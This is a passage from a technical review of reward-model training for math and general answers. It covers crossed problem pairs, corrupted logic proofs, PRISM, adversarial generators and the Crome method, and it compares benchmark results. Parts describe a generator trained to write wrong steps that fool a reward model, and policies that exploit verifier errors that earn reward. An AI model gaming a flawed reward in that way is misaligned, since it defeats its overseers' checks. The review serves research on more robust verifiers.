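Training only on the comparison under x would lose this protection. If y always wins, a model that can tell original solutions from altered ones by their text can reduce the loss without using the problem. The texts may well differ enough for this when a language model writes the altered versions.

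The closest published evaluator is from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), which trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write out its reasoning and then compare two answers to an instruction. To make the training pairs, another language model answered each instruction normally, then wrote a related instruction with a different meaning and a good answer to it. This second answer counted as the losing answer to the original instruction. The researchers didn't also use the pairs in reverse, with the second answer winning under the modified instruction.

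Their model scored 83.8 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, up from 75.4 before training. The score was 80.7 when the losing answers came from a prompt that simply asked for a bad answer, so good answers to the wrong question seem to make better training examples than deliberately bad answers. After five rounds of training, the reasoning score had risen only from 78.5 to 81.0, while the score on difficult chat prompts had risen from 58.9 to 84.2. In a separate comparison of training data, ordinary right and wrong GSM8K solutions gave a reasoning score of 83.0, slightly better than the 81.6 from modified instructions, although the prompts came from different sources.

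*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly compares one-sided and crossed training in models that answer questions about images, where the image takes the place of the problem. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as the number or colour of objects. Each image has a text that is right for it and wrong for the other. Crossed training improved benchmark results by 8.59 per cent on average, and one-sided training by 5.98 per cent. The researchers argue that one-sided training lets a model reject the contrasting images because they look edited, and altered math problems carry a similar risk. But crossed training also uses the second text in each pair, so the extra data could explain some of the difference in results.

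Another study of image models shows that preference data can fail to teach a model to use one of its inputs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preference pairs about images. When they removed all the images from the training data, the result on a test for invented details was about the same. They then added comparisons that paired the same answer with the original image and with a randomly cropped copy, along with a term to keep the preferred answers likely. With both additions, 42 per cent of responses contained invented details, compared with 56 per cent after ordinary preference training. They suggest that such comparisons could help with other inputs that have several parts. A problem and its solution would be such an input, but both image studies trained models to write answers, not to score them.

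### Rules that solve the pairs without checking the reasoning

A model has to combine the problem and the solution to get a loss below 2 log 2, but it may learn a superficial way of combining them, as the pens problem illustrates. This argument is based on that example, not on a published result.

The number matcher, which only checks whether the problem's numbers appear in the solution, ranks the solutions in the table above correctly under both problems. Under x it scores y′ lower because y′ contains no 12, and under x′ it scores y lower because y contains no 15. If a full match is worth 4 points, both margins are 4 and the total loss is about 0.04. The same rule works for almost any numerical perturbation, so a model trained only on these could reach a very low loss without learning to check the steps.

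Numerical pairs might not teach the model much. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, one process reward model's scores already fell sharply when the numbers in the problem changed. A model like that would rank most numerical pairs correctly before training on them, and training changes a model very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The number matcher fails on the altered dependency because the $58 and $36 solutions use the same numbers from the problem. It gives both solutions the same score under both problems, so the loss is exactly 2 log 2. But the model could still learn to associate "off each pen" with subtracting first and "off the total" with subtracting last. It is unclear whether this rule is a shortcut, since connecting phrases to operations is part of understanding a word problem. Either way, the rule is fragile, because a model that had learned only the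 word "each" would fail on a problem where a shop "knocks $2 off the price of a pen".

Other changes defeat phrase matching but leave room for different rules. The table gives a cheap rule that would solve each kind of pair.

| Problem x | Problem x′ | Answers | A cheap rule that ranks both comparisons correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pens at $5, $2 off the total | 15 pens at $5, $2 off the total | $58 and $73 | every number in the problem appears in the solution |
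| 12 pens at $5, $2 off the total | 12 pens at $5, $2 off each | $58 and $36 | "off each" goes with subtracting first |
| 12 pens at $5, $2 off the total; find the price paid | pens at $5, $2 off the total, $58 paid; find the number of pens | $58 and 12 pens | the final answer is not a number from the problem |
| 12 pens at $5, $2 off each | 5 pens at $12, $2 off each | $36 and $50 | the 2 comes off the number that follows the dollar sign |

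The third row turns the answer into a given and one of the givens into the unknown. *ReverseMath* (2026) generates such problems to train models that solve math problems. Adding them to GSM8K training gave the best result in 14 of 24 comparisons with an untrained model and one trained on duplicated GSM8K problems. These problems could suit reward model training because both solutions contain all the numbers from both problems. The last row uses the same numbers and phrases in both problems, so the model has to work out what each number stands for.

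None of these rules works for all four rows, so a mixture of changes should be harder to solve with a simple rule than any one kind of change alone. A model could still learn several rules and switch between them. Whether it does would depend on how many kinds of change the data contain, and probably on the model's size.

Solutions that restate the problem give the model another shortcut. If y′ begins "With $2 off each pen", the model can match it to x′ by comparing the wording, without using the calculation. One remedy is to reword the problem after writing the solution, so that the solution no longer echoes it. CROP's combination of a paraphrase and a changed problem would suit this. Another remedy is to write some solutions as bare equations.

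Irrelevant facts can also make the number matcher choose the wrong solution. Suppose the problem mentions that the shop has 30 pencils, and one solution wrongly adds them to the pens. The matcher scores that solution higher because it contains all the numbers in the problem, while the correct one leaves out the 30. Mirzadeh and colleagues made test problems with irrelevant clauses like this, and the accuracy of models solving them fell by up to 65 per cent.

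A more basic limit is that crossed pairs contain no arithmetic mistakes, because every solution is valid for one of the two problems. A model could rank every pair correctly by solving the problem itself and comparing only the final answers. It would also accept "12 × 5 = 62, 62 − 4 = 58". Crossed pairs can teach a model to check that a solution answers the right problem, but ordinary wrong solutions are still needed to teach it to check the steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) is part of a separate line of work on supervising the steps.

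### What researchers have used altered problems for

Most sets of altered problems exist to test whether language models can solve them. In GSM-Symbolic, for example, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across 50 versions of the test differed by more than 12 points, although only names and numbers changed between versions. *LPDS* (2026) adds more names, objects and other values to the same templates and keeps the logic fixed.

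Barker and colleagues tested three open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and found that accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12 to 26 points when they changed the numbers. On two sets of simpler problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98 per cent. They altered only problems that the source model had solved, so a model's accuracy could fall but not rise. Some of the altered problems may be faulty despite the checks. This would matter even more in training, because each fault produces wrong labels.

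The dataset in *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to altering dependencies. Twelve annotators, all doctoral students, took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and wrote two versions of each with as few edits as possible. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one. Each version has a new answer, which a second annotator checked.

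In one of the original problems, three of the ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Three people in consecutive seats meet this condition in a third of their possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

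A crossed pair contains that mistake, because it offers a solution to x as a solution to x′. Huang and colleagues examined cases where a model solved an easier version of a problem but then failed the hard one. They estimated that 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors in these cases, and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, came from applying a remembered method or assumption that no longer fitted. These estimates rest on 20 errors, and newer models may make the mistake less often. Still, they suggest that crossed pairs would train a reward model on errors that language models really make, whereas randomly swapped problems would not.

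MATH-Perturb has too few problems for much training, but it could serve as a test. The old solutions are available, but each hard version would need a new one. Some of the changes also alter the numbers, by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a key number much larger, and the number matcher could spot those.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful experiment would start from one language model and train several reward models on the same number of examples, each with a different kind of data:

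- ordinary right and wrong solutions to both the original and the altered problems, with no crossing
- one-sided pairs, where the original solution always wins
- crossed pairs with changed numbers
- crossed pairs with changed dependencies
- an equal mix of crossed dependency pairs and ordinary right and wrong solutions

The first set is the most important control because the model trained on it sees the same altered problems as the others. Any advantage the other models have over it must therefore come from how their pairs are built, not from the variety of problems.

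The test problems should come from templates that none of the models saw in training. A test case would count as correct only if the model ranks the solutions correctly under both problems. A model that ignores the problem would score zero, and one that picks at random would score about 25 per cent. With 400 test cases, the random model's score would vary by only about 4 points either way.

If the model trained on changed numbers does well on new numbers but can't handle changed dependencies, it has probably learned to match numbers. If the model trained on changed dependencies also handles the last row of the table above, where the phrases stay the same, phrase matching can't fully explain its performance. The tests also need edits that should not change the ranking, such as replacing "12 pens" with "a dozen pens". *RMGAP* includes two paraphrases of each prompt for a similar purpose.

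The researchers should also run the models with the problem missing or swapped, and with the solution missing. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) did this for a verifier that judges whether a problem has been correctly translated into a formal encoding for a solver program. The verifier scored 0.781 on the paper's measure of how well it judged when the problem was missing, and 0.25 lower when it was given the wrong problem. It must have been comparing the encoding with the problem, because the wrong problem hurt its score more than a missing one. But the untrained version scored 0.751 from the problem alone, because some problems tend to get good encodings and others bad ones. Crossed pairs rule out this clue, since every problem has one right and one wrong solution.

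A separate test should use solutions that address the right problem but contain one invalid step. There is little reason to expect crossed pairs to help here, so an improvement would be good evidence that learning to compare a solution with its problem also helps a model check the reasoning. Finally, the models should choose among solutions that a language model wrote without special prompting, with the wrong ones sorted into those that misread the problem and those with other mistakes. Crossed training should help most with the first group. If the uncrossed control does just as well on that group, the benefit comes from training on more problems rather than from the crossing.

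## Training on altered reasoning steps

A reward model needs examples of wrong steps to learn that 12 × 5 = 62 is wrong, and crossed pairs don't contain any. Several research groups create such examples by keeping the problem and earlier steps fixed and changing what comes next.

This work gives the most direct evidence on whether training can improve the detection of invalid reasoning, because the labels mark whether a step follows, and several of the tests measure how often a model accepts a wrong step or finds the first error. But the gains over other training methods are small, about half a point to three points on average scores.

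### Breaking one step of a proof

Chi and Wang, in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from small proofs in formal logic, because a program can check every step of them. Each step applies a rule to known facts and draws a conclusion. From each correct proof they make a wrong one that is identical up to a chosen step, and they call the pair a first-error counterfactual. The method has five stages:

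1. Starting from a target conclusion, the software works backwards through rules from a pool of templates until it reaches basic facts. A symbolic prover, which is a program that tests whether a statement follows from others, checks each step.
2. The software picks an intermediate step and corrupts it in a way that fits the step's rule. If the rule is "exactly one of A and B is true", the corrupted step might treat it as "A and B are both true or both false".
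3. The prover tests whether the corrupted conclusion follows from the facts and the earlier steps. If it does, the software discards the example.
4. The prover recomputes the later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true.
5. A language model translates both proofs into English, using the same background story and the same wording for each fact.

Suppose a shop sells pens. It sells exactly one of pens and pencils, exactly one of pencils and brushes, and exactly one of brushes and clay. Does it sell clay?

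| Step | Correct proof | Corrupted proof | Label in the corrupted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It sells pens, so it doesn't sell pencils. | the same | right |
| 2 | It doesn't sell pencils, so it sells brushes. | It doesn't sell pencils, so it doesn't sell brushes. | wrong |
| 3 | It sells brushes, so it doesn't sell clay. | It doesn't sell brushes, so it sells clay. | wrong |

The first error in the corrupted proof is in step 2, which states the opposite of what the earlier steps imply. Step 3 applies its rule correctly, but to a false premise. The method still labels step 3 wrong, as it does every step after the first error, because the original facts don't support it.

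Recomputing step 3 removes an easy clue. If step 3 still began "It sells brushes", it would contradict step 2, and a model could use that contradiction to spot the corrupted proof without working out which of the two statements follows from the rules.

Chi and Wang use eleven types of error. Three of them involve confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one", and make up 54 per cent of the 20,000 training examples. Another four, about 21 per cent, concern the structure of the proof: using a rule backwards, reasoning in a circle, repeating a step, or using a fact before deriving it. The test in stage 3 doesn't work for these four because the conclusion may be true, so the software checks the direction and order of the steps instead.

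Some of these structural errors are arguably valid steps. The paper defines a step as valid if its conclusion can be derived from the starting facts and the earlier steps. In one published example, about a baker named Monkey Buns, the correct proof derives a fact in step 4 and uses it in step 5. The corrupted proof skips step 4 and goes straight to the conclusion of step 5. That conclusion still meets the definition, because step 4 needed only facts that were already available. Skipped and repeated steps make up about a tenth of the data, and labeling them as errors trains a model to require a complete proof without repetition, which is a stricter standard than validity.

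During training, the model sees the goal, the starting information, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs "true" or "false". The loss ranks the score of the right word above the score of the wrong one. Chi and Wang don't give a formula, but the usual form would be

L = −log σ( s_right − s_wrong ) = −log [ e^(s_right) / ( e^(s_right) + e^(s_wrong) ) ]

where s_right and s_wrong are the scores of the two words. This is ordinary cross-entropy over two options. If this reading is correct, the loss never directly compares a step with its corrupted version, and the pairing only determines which examples are in the data.

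### Results in logic and mathematics

Chi and Wang trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested them with best-of-8 selection on seven sets of questions related to logic. The original language model wrote the candidates, and the reward model picked the one whose lowest step score was highest. The average accuracy was:

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
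| Original model, no further training | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison model, trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Trained on the corrupted proofs | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The new models scored higher than the original models by 6.3 points for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen, but they led the best comparison model by only 1.6 and 0.5 points, and the paper reports no error margins. The Qwen comparison models were also at a disadvantage, because they were adapted to mathematics and the tests were in logic. On an object-tracking test, both new models scored about 10 points below the best comparison model.

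For Llama, it isn't clear that the reward model beats a simple majority vote among the eight answers. The appendix gives the vote an average of 0.574, but the seven results in the same row average 0.609, which is higher than the reward model's 0.591. At least one entry in that table must be wrong, because the vote scores 0.720 on the temporal reasoning questions, while the table gives only 0.604 as the share of those questions with any correct candidate. For Qwen, the reward model beats the vote by 0.615 to 0.540.

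Chi and Wang ran the Llama model on ProcessBench to see whether the training transfers to mathematics, which the training data did not include. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first error in wrong solutions and one for recognising that correct solutions have no error. F1 rose clearly with more training data, from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The final score is still very low compared with the average of about 73 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a specialised model.

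None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pairing. The sets of 5,000 and 20,000 examples differ in size, and the comparison models learned from different subjects and sources. A control would use the same number of prover-checked steps, with the wrong ones taken from unrelated proofs. If it did as well, the benefit would come from reliable labels and more data rather than from pairing.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that reliable labels can help without any pairs. They had the same two base models write formal solutions, then used the programs Z3 and Isabelle to find the wrong steps, so the errors were the models' own. After the reward models were trained on 40,000 such steps, half of them wrong, the chance that they scored a right step higher than a wrong one on ProcessBench rose from 67.4 to 77.3 per cent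 for Llama and from 75.9 to 85.8 per cent for Qwen. These figures aren't comparable with F1 scores, so they don't show which method is better.

Chi and Wang also used 100 of their proofs, each with 7 to 10 steps, to test general language models. Gemini-3.1 judged 94.1 per cent of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5 per cent of cases. GPT-5 judged 86.6 per cent of steps correctly and found the first error in 57.5 per cent of cases. Chi and Wang don't report results on this test for the reward models they trained, which would have shown whether the training taught those models to find this kind of error in new proofs.

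The gap between the two measures could come from mistakes on individual steps adding up, without finding the first error needing a separate skill. To find an error in step 5, a model has to judge all five steps correctly. With 94.1 per cent accuracy per step and independent mistakes, it would do this 74 per cent of the time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test for language models that use tools, has a similar gap. Its best model judged 81.6 per cent of steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8 per cent of cases.

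### PRISM and steps that come too early

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on wrong steps that reward models accept. On PRMBench, a benchmark with a label for each step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69 per cent of the wrong steps but rejected only 4 per cent of the right ones. The paper attributes this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73 per cent of the steps are correct, but only 14 per cent of the full solutions are.

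They argue that accepting wrong solutions is worse than rejecting right ones. Suppose a share p of a language model's solutions are correct, and the reward model simply accepts or rejects each one. It wrongly accepts a share α of the wrong solutions and wrongly rejects a share β of the correct ones. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

p(1 − β) / [ p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α ]

If α is 0, the limit on accuracy is 1 for any β below 1, so wrong rejections only increase the number of samples needed. Any α above 0 keeps the limit below 1. With p = 0.3 and β = 0, the limit is 0.38 when α = 0.69 and 0.48 when α = 0.47.

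Wrong rejections also lower the limit once α is above 0, so the two kinds of error are less separate than this suggests. In the same example with α = 0.47, raising β from 0 to 0.13 lowers the limit from 0.48 to 0.44. Still, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks in reinforcement learning, supports the focus on wrong acceptances. Training stalls or collapses when the language model can find and repeat an error that earns reward, whereas random errors mostly slow training.

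The proposed method, PRISM, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to two possible next steps:

L = −log σ( r(x, h, a⁺) − r(x, h, a⁻) )

Here x is the problem, h is the list of earlier steps, a⁺ is a right next step and a⁻ is a wrong one.

Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs from the human labels in PRM800K. They raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong next steps. In the pens problem, the right first step is 12 × 5 = 60. The step 60 − 2 = 58 is correct arithmetic, but it comes too early as a first step because the $60 cost of the pens hasn't been calculated yet. Such steps are hard negatives because they belong to the right solution and look plausible.

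PRISM's weakness is that it counts a step as wrong based only on its position. Suppose a customer buys 12 pens at $5 each and 4 notebooks at $3 each. The solution calculates the cost of the pens first and then the notebooks, but either order is valid. PRISM can still use 4 × 3 = 12 as a wrong first step. By contrast, Shihab and colleagues count a reordered solution as equally correct if the new order respects the dependencies between steps. PRISM has no such check, so it may teach a model to prefer the usual order of steps over other valid orders.

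PRISM also trains in stages, starting with pairs where the right step already scores much higher than the wrong one and moving to pairs where the gap is small. It discards pairs where the wrong step scores higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. But these are the pairs the model initially gets wrong, and arguably the ones it most needs. The stages use about 132,000 pairs in all.

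Agrawal and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on PRMBench, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B:

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, in stages | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Loss on single steps, 132,000 examples including early steps | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
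| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, in stages | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

This comparison is a better test of cause than anything in the work on corrupted proofs. The extra data barely helped when training used the single-step loss, and the pairwise loss helped only moderately on the smaller dataset. Combining the two produced the large drop. However, no version used 132,000 pairs of another kind, so the drop could come from having more pairs rather than from the early steps.

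The overall score rose by only 2.5 points because the model also rejected more correct steps, which far outnumber wrong ones in PRMBench. The published rates imply that PRISM wrongly accepted about 2,900 fewer steps than the original model but wrongly rejected about 6,800 more, so it misjudged more steps in total. The change could still help in best-of-N, where accepting a wrong solution is harmful.

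The results by error type suggest that PRISM mainly taught the model about the order of steps. Scores rose from 55.0 to 66.0 for detecting circular reasoning and from 57.7 to 62.4 for detecting missing prerequisites. The average score for soundness, which covers errors such as false statements and inconsistent steps, stayed at 71.0. On ProcessBench, F1 hardly changed on the two easier sets of problems and fell by one to two points on the two harder ones, although the abstract describes an improvement on that benchmark.

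Results were better when the reward model guided another model. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33 per cent in best-of-N and 22 per cent when the scores guided the solution step by step, although their MATH-500 tests used only 100 problems. In reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5 per cent with PRISM and 31.2 per cent with the original reward model. Accuracy with PRISM was also 1.6 points higher on MATH-500 but slightly lower on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

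### A generator that learns to fool the reward model

Training on a fixed set of wrong steps has the drawback that the model may learn to recognise only those kinds of error. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a second model, the generator, to keep producing new ones. It takes a correct step from a solution in the MATH dataset and rewrites it, and the reward model judges whether the result is correct. Both start from Llama 3.1 8B and learn by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

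| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Reward for the generator | Reward for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still right | right | −1 | +1 |
| Still right | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator is rewarded only when it writes a wrong step that the reward model accepts, so obvious errors stop being rewarded as the reward model improves. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the reward model are correct steps from the dataset, and the other half are wrong steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The steps from earlier versions are meant to keep the reward model able to catch older errors.

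One published example uses a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it made no arithmetic errors but used the wrong method. It found the right probabilities for the two cases, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average and got 1/4. An odd first roll happens only a third of the time, so the correct answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

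Automatic rules determine whether a rewritten step is labeled wrong. The step must stay close to the original in length, wording and meaning. The rules then compare its formulas and numbers with the original's and check for problems such as division by zero or inconsistent units. They can mislabel a valid step that takes a different approach. For example, if the original step gives the amount a customer owes as $60 before the discount, a rewrite that gives $58 after the discount has a different formula and number but is also correct.

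Juneja and colleagues mostly measured how well the reward model guided other language models through five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on data from tree searches. The results they list give a gain of about 2.3 points when each problem set counts equally. The paper also wrongly lists an average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS with the solver Gemma-3-27B, when the five results behind it average 79.9. The paper's claim that ReST-MCTS gets worse with larger solvers relies on the incorrect average.

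On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the new model did not beat ReST-MCTS with any of the four solvers, but on the harder OlympiadBench it led by 3.7 to 6.4 points. This pattern is encouraging because it fits the idea that training on a changing set of errors helps with unfamiliar problems. A comparison model labelled "Hard Neg.", presumably trained on a fixed set of difficult wrong steps, averaged 80.0 with the largest solver, against 83.3 for adversarial training.

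The method seems to depend heavily on stable training. Two models that learn against each other can cycle without converging, so Juneja and colleagues used an optimiser that accounts for the previous update and added a bonus for varied outputs. Without these two additions, average accuracy on three problem sets fell from 85.2 to 78.4, and adversarial training did worse than ReST-MCTS on all three.

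Gemma-3-12B scored 86.8 per cent on MATH500 when trained with the new reward model, compared with 83.0 with ReST-MCTS and 80.0 with rewards for final answers alone. A reward model can improve these scores without finding errors more precisely, for example by preferring solutions that tend to succeed. The only direct test of step judgements used part of PRM800K, where the new model agreed with the human labels more often than the alternatives did. No experiment tested whether it could find the first error in a solution.

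One solution simplified (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) by cancelling x − 1, then set x = 1. The new model flagged the hidden division by zero, which ReST-MCTS missed. But the new model accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely wrote errors about a theorem's conditions.

An earlier adversarial method, *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), judges an altered step by whether a language model can still solve the problem after it. The language model continues the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. The method keeps the pair only if at least 75 per cent of the attempts succeed after the original step and none do after the altered one. The paper's trained model, which writes a short critique before its verdict, improved from 70.8 to 77.7 per cent accuracy on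 ProcessBench. The strict threshold avoids many false labels, but it discards errors that a solver can notice and repair, and it could still count a valid step as wrong if that step leads to a dead end.

### Labels, natural errors and editing traces

The three main methods differ in how they label steps and where their wrong steps come from:

| Method | What makes a step count as wrong | How natural the errors are | Trace that a model could learn |
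|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted proofs | a prover, or rules about structure | low: templates in formal logic | the conclusion contradicts the stated goal |
| PRISM | human labels, or position in the solution | mixed: real steps, many in the wrong place | the step uses a number that hasn't appeared yet |
| Adversarial training | automatic comparison with a correct step | fairly high, but limited by what the generator can write | the generator's writing style |

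The prover gives the most reliable labels, except for the structural errors. Labels are less certain when a language model both inserts and checks the errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one of the researchers examined 40 intended errors that a model had inserted into scientific papers and that had passed automatic checks. Of these, 33 were real errors, 2 were not, and 5 were ambiguous.

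Even with reliable labels, the errors may not be realistic. More than a third of the corrupted proofs contain a mistake about "exactly one of A and B", which is probably rare in ordinary mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling errors that models make on their own, but they can do this only where a formal tool can check the steps. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examines a similar concern about teaching language models to correct themselves.

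An editing trace is a feature left by the editing that lets a model recognise the wrong examples without checking the reasoning. The corrupted proofs may have one because the model sees each proof's goal during training. In one example, the goal is to prove that London, a person in the story, learned to navigate by sound, but the corrupted proof concludes that London did not. A model could mark that step wrong just by comparing the two statements. This shortcut works only if the error reaches the final conclusion, and it would be useless on an ordinary problem, where the answer isn't given in advance.

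The wording could also reveal which steps are wrong, because the language model that translates the proofs has that information. Chi and Wang tell it to avoid words such as "mistake" and "invalid". In their main experiments, they also limit the risk by giving the reward model each step's facts, rule and conclusion, without requiring the freer explanation.

PRISM moves steps without changing their text, but a model can still detect some moved steps from surface patterns. For example, if 60 − 2 = 58 is moved to the start of a solution, the 60 appears neither in the problem nor in an earlier step, so a model could reject the step by matching numbers. It could also learn that a step beginning "Therefore, the answer is" is wrong near the start of a solution.

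In adversarial training, the correct steps come from the dataset and the wrong ones from the generator, so a reward model could reduce its errors by learning to tell the two sources apart. That can't explain all of the results, because the model also did well on PRM800K, where a language model wrote both the right and wrong steps. A simple control would be to have the generator reword correct steps without changing their meaning and include these as correct examples. For all three methods, researchers could also train a classifier on the altered steps with the problem, goal and earlier steps removed. If it still identified wrong steps whose errors depend on that context, the editing must have left a trace in the text. None of the three papers reports such a test.

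## Training on answers with better or worse content: the Crome method

Corrupting a single step works when an answer consists of steps that a program or a rule can check. Answers to general questions have other qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. To make a reward model sensitive to these qualities, Srivastava and colleagues' Crome method (short for "causally robust reward modeling") creates training pairs by changing one quality at a time. To encourage invariance, it also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and trains the model to have no preference between them.

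In the main experiments, with a 9-billion-parameter base model, Crome raised the reasoning score on the RewardBench benchmark by 4.5 to 8.5 points over ordinary training. This improvement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because the benchmark's math pairs contain a formatting clue and Crome showed no gain on a newer math test.

### Answers under the wrong question

Crome's main point of comparison is RRM ("robust reward model"), an earlier method. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the possible causes of a preference into two kinds: how well the answers serve the question, and surface patterns, which depend on the answers alone. In ordinary preference data both answers fit the question, so training can't separate the two causes when they favor the same answer.

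RRM weakens this link by borrowing answers from elsewhere in the dataset. Each question keeps its own preferred and rejected answers and gets four more, taken from two other questions. Simple rules then label the new comparisons:

- Either of the question's own answers beats any borrowed answer. Even the rejected one wins, on the assumption that it at least addresses the question.
- Two borrowed answers tie.

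This gives 14 new comparisons per question, 8 with a winner and 6 ties. The borrowed answers are about as long and as neatly formatted as the question's own, since they come from the same dataset. If the rejected solution to the pens problem is one terse line and a borrowed answer is a long bulleted essay on gardening, the terse line wins. After many such comparisons, length and bullets predict the winner less well.

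Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 700,000 ordinary pairs and about 1.7 million of the new comparisons. In best-of-64, it chose answers averaging 1,770 characters, compared with about 3,000 for a standard model. Its chosen answers also had a higher length-corrected win rate against GPT-4, 62.8 per cent compared with 40.5. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that borrowed answers are effective.

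On RewardBench, the average score rose from 80.61 to 84.15, but the reasoning score fell from 94.58 to 90.62. Liu and colleagues suspect that surface patterns matter less in math and code. The new comparisons also do little to train a model to check reasoning, because it can tell a solution to the pens problem from an essay on gardening by topic alone.

### Which qualities to change

Crome starts from a causal graph. An answer A to a question Q has quality attributes C(A), such as accuracy, and surface attributes SP(A), such as length. The true reward depends only on the question and the quality attributes:

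R* = f( Q, C(A) )

Surface attributes can still correlate with quality in the data, for example because careful writers also take care over layout. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between quality and reward would stay the same with different annotators or writers, while the link between style and reward might change.

Crome uses a language model to choose which attributes count as quality, because the graph doesn't determine them. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given each question with its two answers and listed five important attributes for rating an answer, with weights that add up to 1. The prompt for this step doesn't mention causality. For a question asking for a table of two potential causes of global warming, Gemini listed accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

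This list treats format and conciseness as quality, although format and length are standard examples of surface patterns. That is sensible when a question asks for a table, where a fixed list of surface patterns would wrongly treat format as irrelevant. But it also means that a "causal" attribute in Crome is one that Gemini considers important. The model did clearly worse on RewardBench when the researchers instead used emoji, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice as the attributes for every question.

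### Upgraded, degraded and tied answers

For each attribute, Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to improve that attribute and the preferred answer to worsen it, with instructions to change nothing else. This produces ten rewrites per original pair. The reward model should score each improved answer above its original and each worsened answer below it.

In the preferred answer about global warming, greenhouse gases warm the planet by trapping heat. In the version with degraded accuracy, they warm it by making the sky brighter, so the reward model should score the original higher. The rejected answer lists the sources of these gases without explaining how they cause warming, and it cites a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The version with upgraded accuracy adds that the gases trap heat, so it should score higher than the rejected answer.

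These labels record only which of two versions is better. The preferred answer, which is the original, wrongly claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight, when forests are usually darker than the land that replaces them. The label is still right because the degraded version is worse.

With a further prompt, a language model checks whether the chosen attribute changed noticeably and everything else stayed the same. In this example, it rejected the conciseness upgrade, which had lost the table's header row. It accepted the accuracy upgrade, although that version is also longer and no longer mentions the missing table.

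The ties are meant to counter such side effects. The method puts two answers to the same question, either the original pair or an answer and its rewrite, under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie. In one published example, two similar summaries of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy, appear under a question about how two serial cable standards differ for a programmer. If the model prefers the summary with the longer list of themes, training reduces that preference.

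### The filter and the loss

The original data are about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and there are about 20 times as many new comparisons. Crome thins these out with a filter from RRM. A standard model trained on the original pairs predicts the probability that one answer wins, and a comparison stays only if the prediction is more than 0.2 away from its target. For a degraded pair the target is 1, so the pair stays if the model gives the original answer less than an 80 per cent chance of winning. For a tie the target is 0.5, so the pair stays if the model gives either answer more than a 70 per cent chance. The final dataset, including the original pairs, is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so the two checks together keep roughly an eighth of the new comparisons.

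Crome thus concentrates on pairs the standard model gets wrong, whereas PRISM discards them. Crome's filter could also raise the share of labelling mistakes. If 2 in every 100 new labels were wrong and both passed the filter, they would make up about a sixth of the remaining labels.

The loss has one sum for comparisons with a winner and one for ties:

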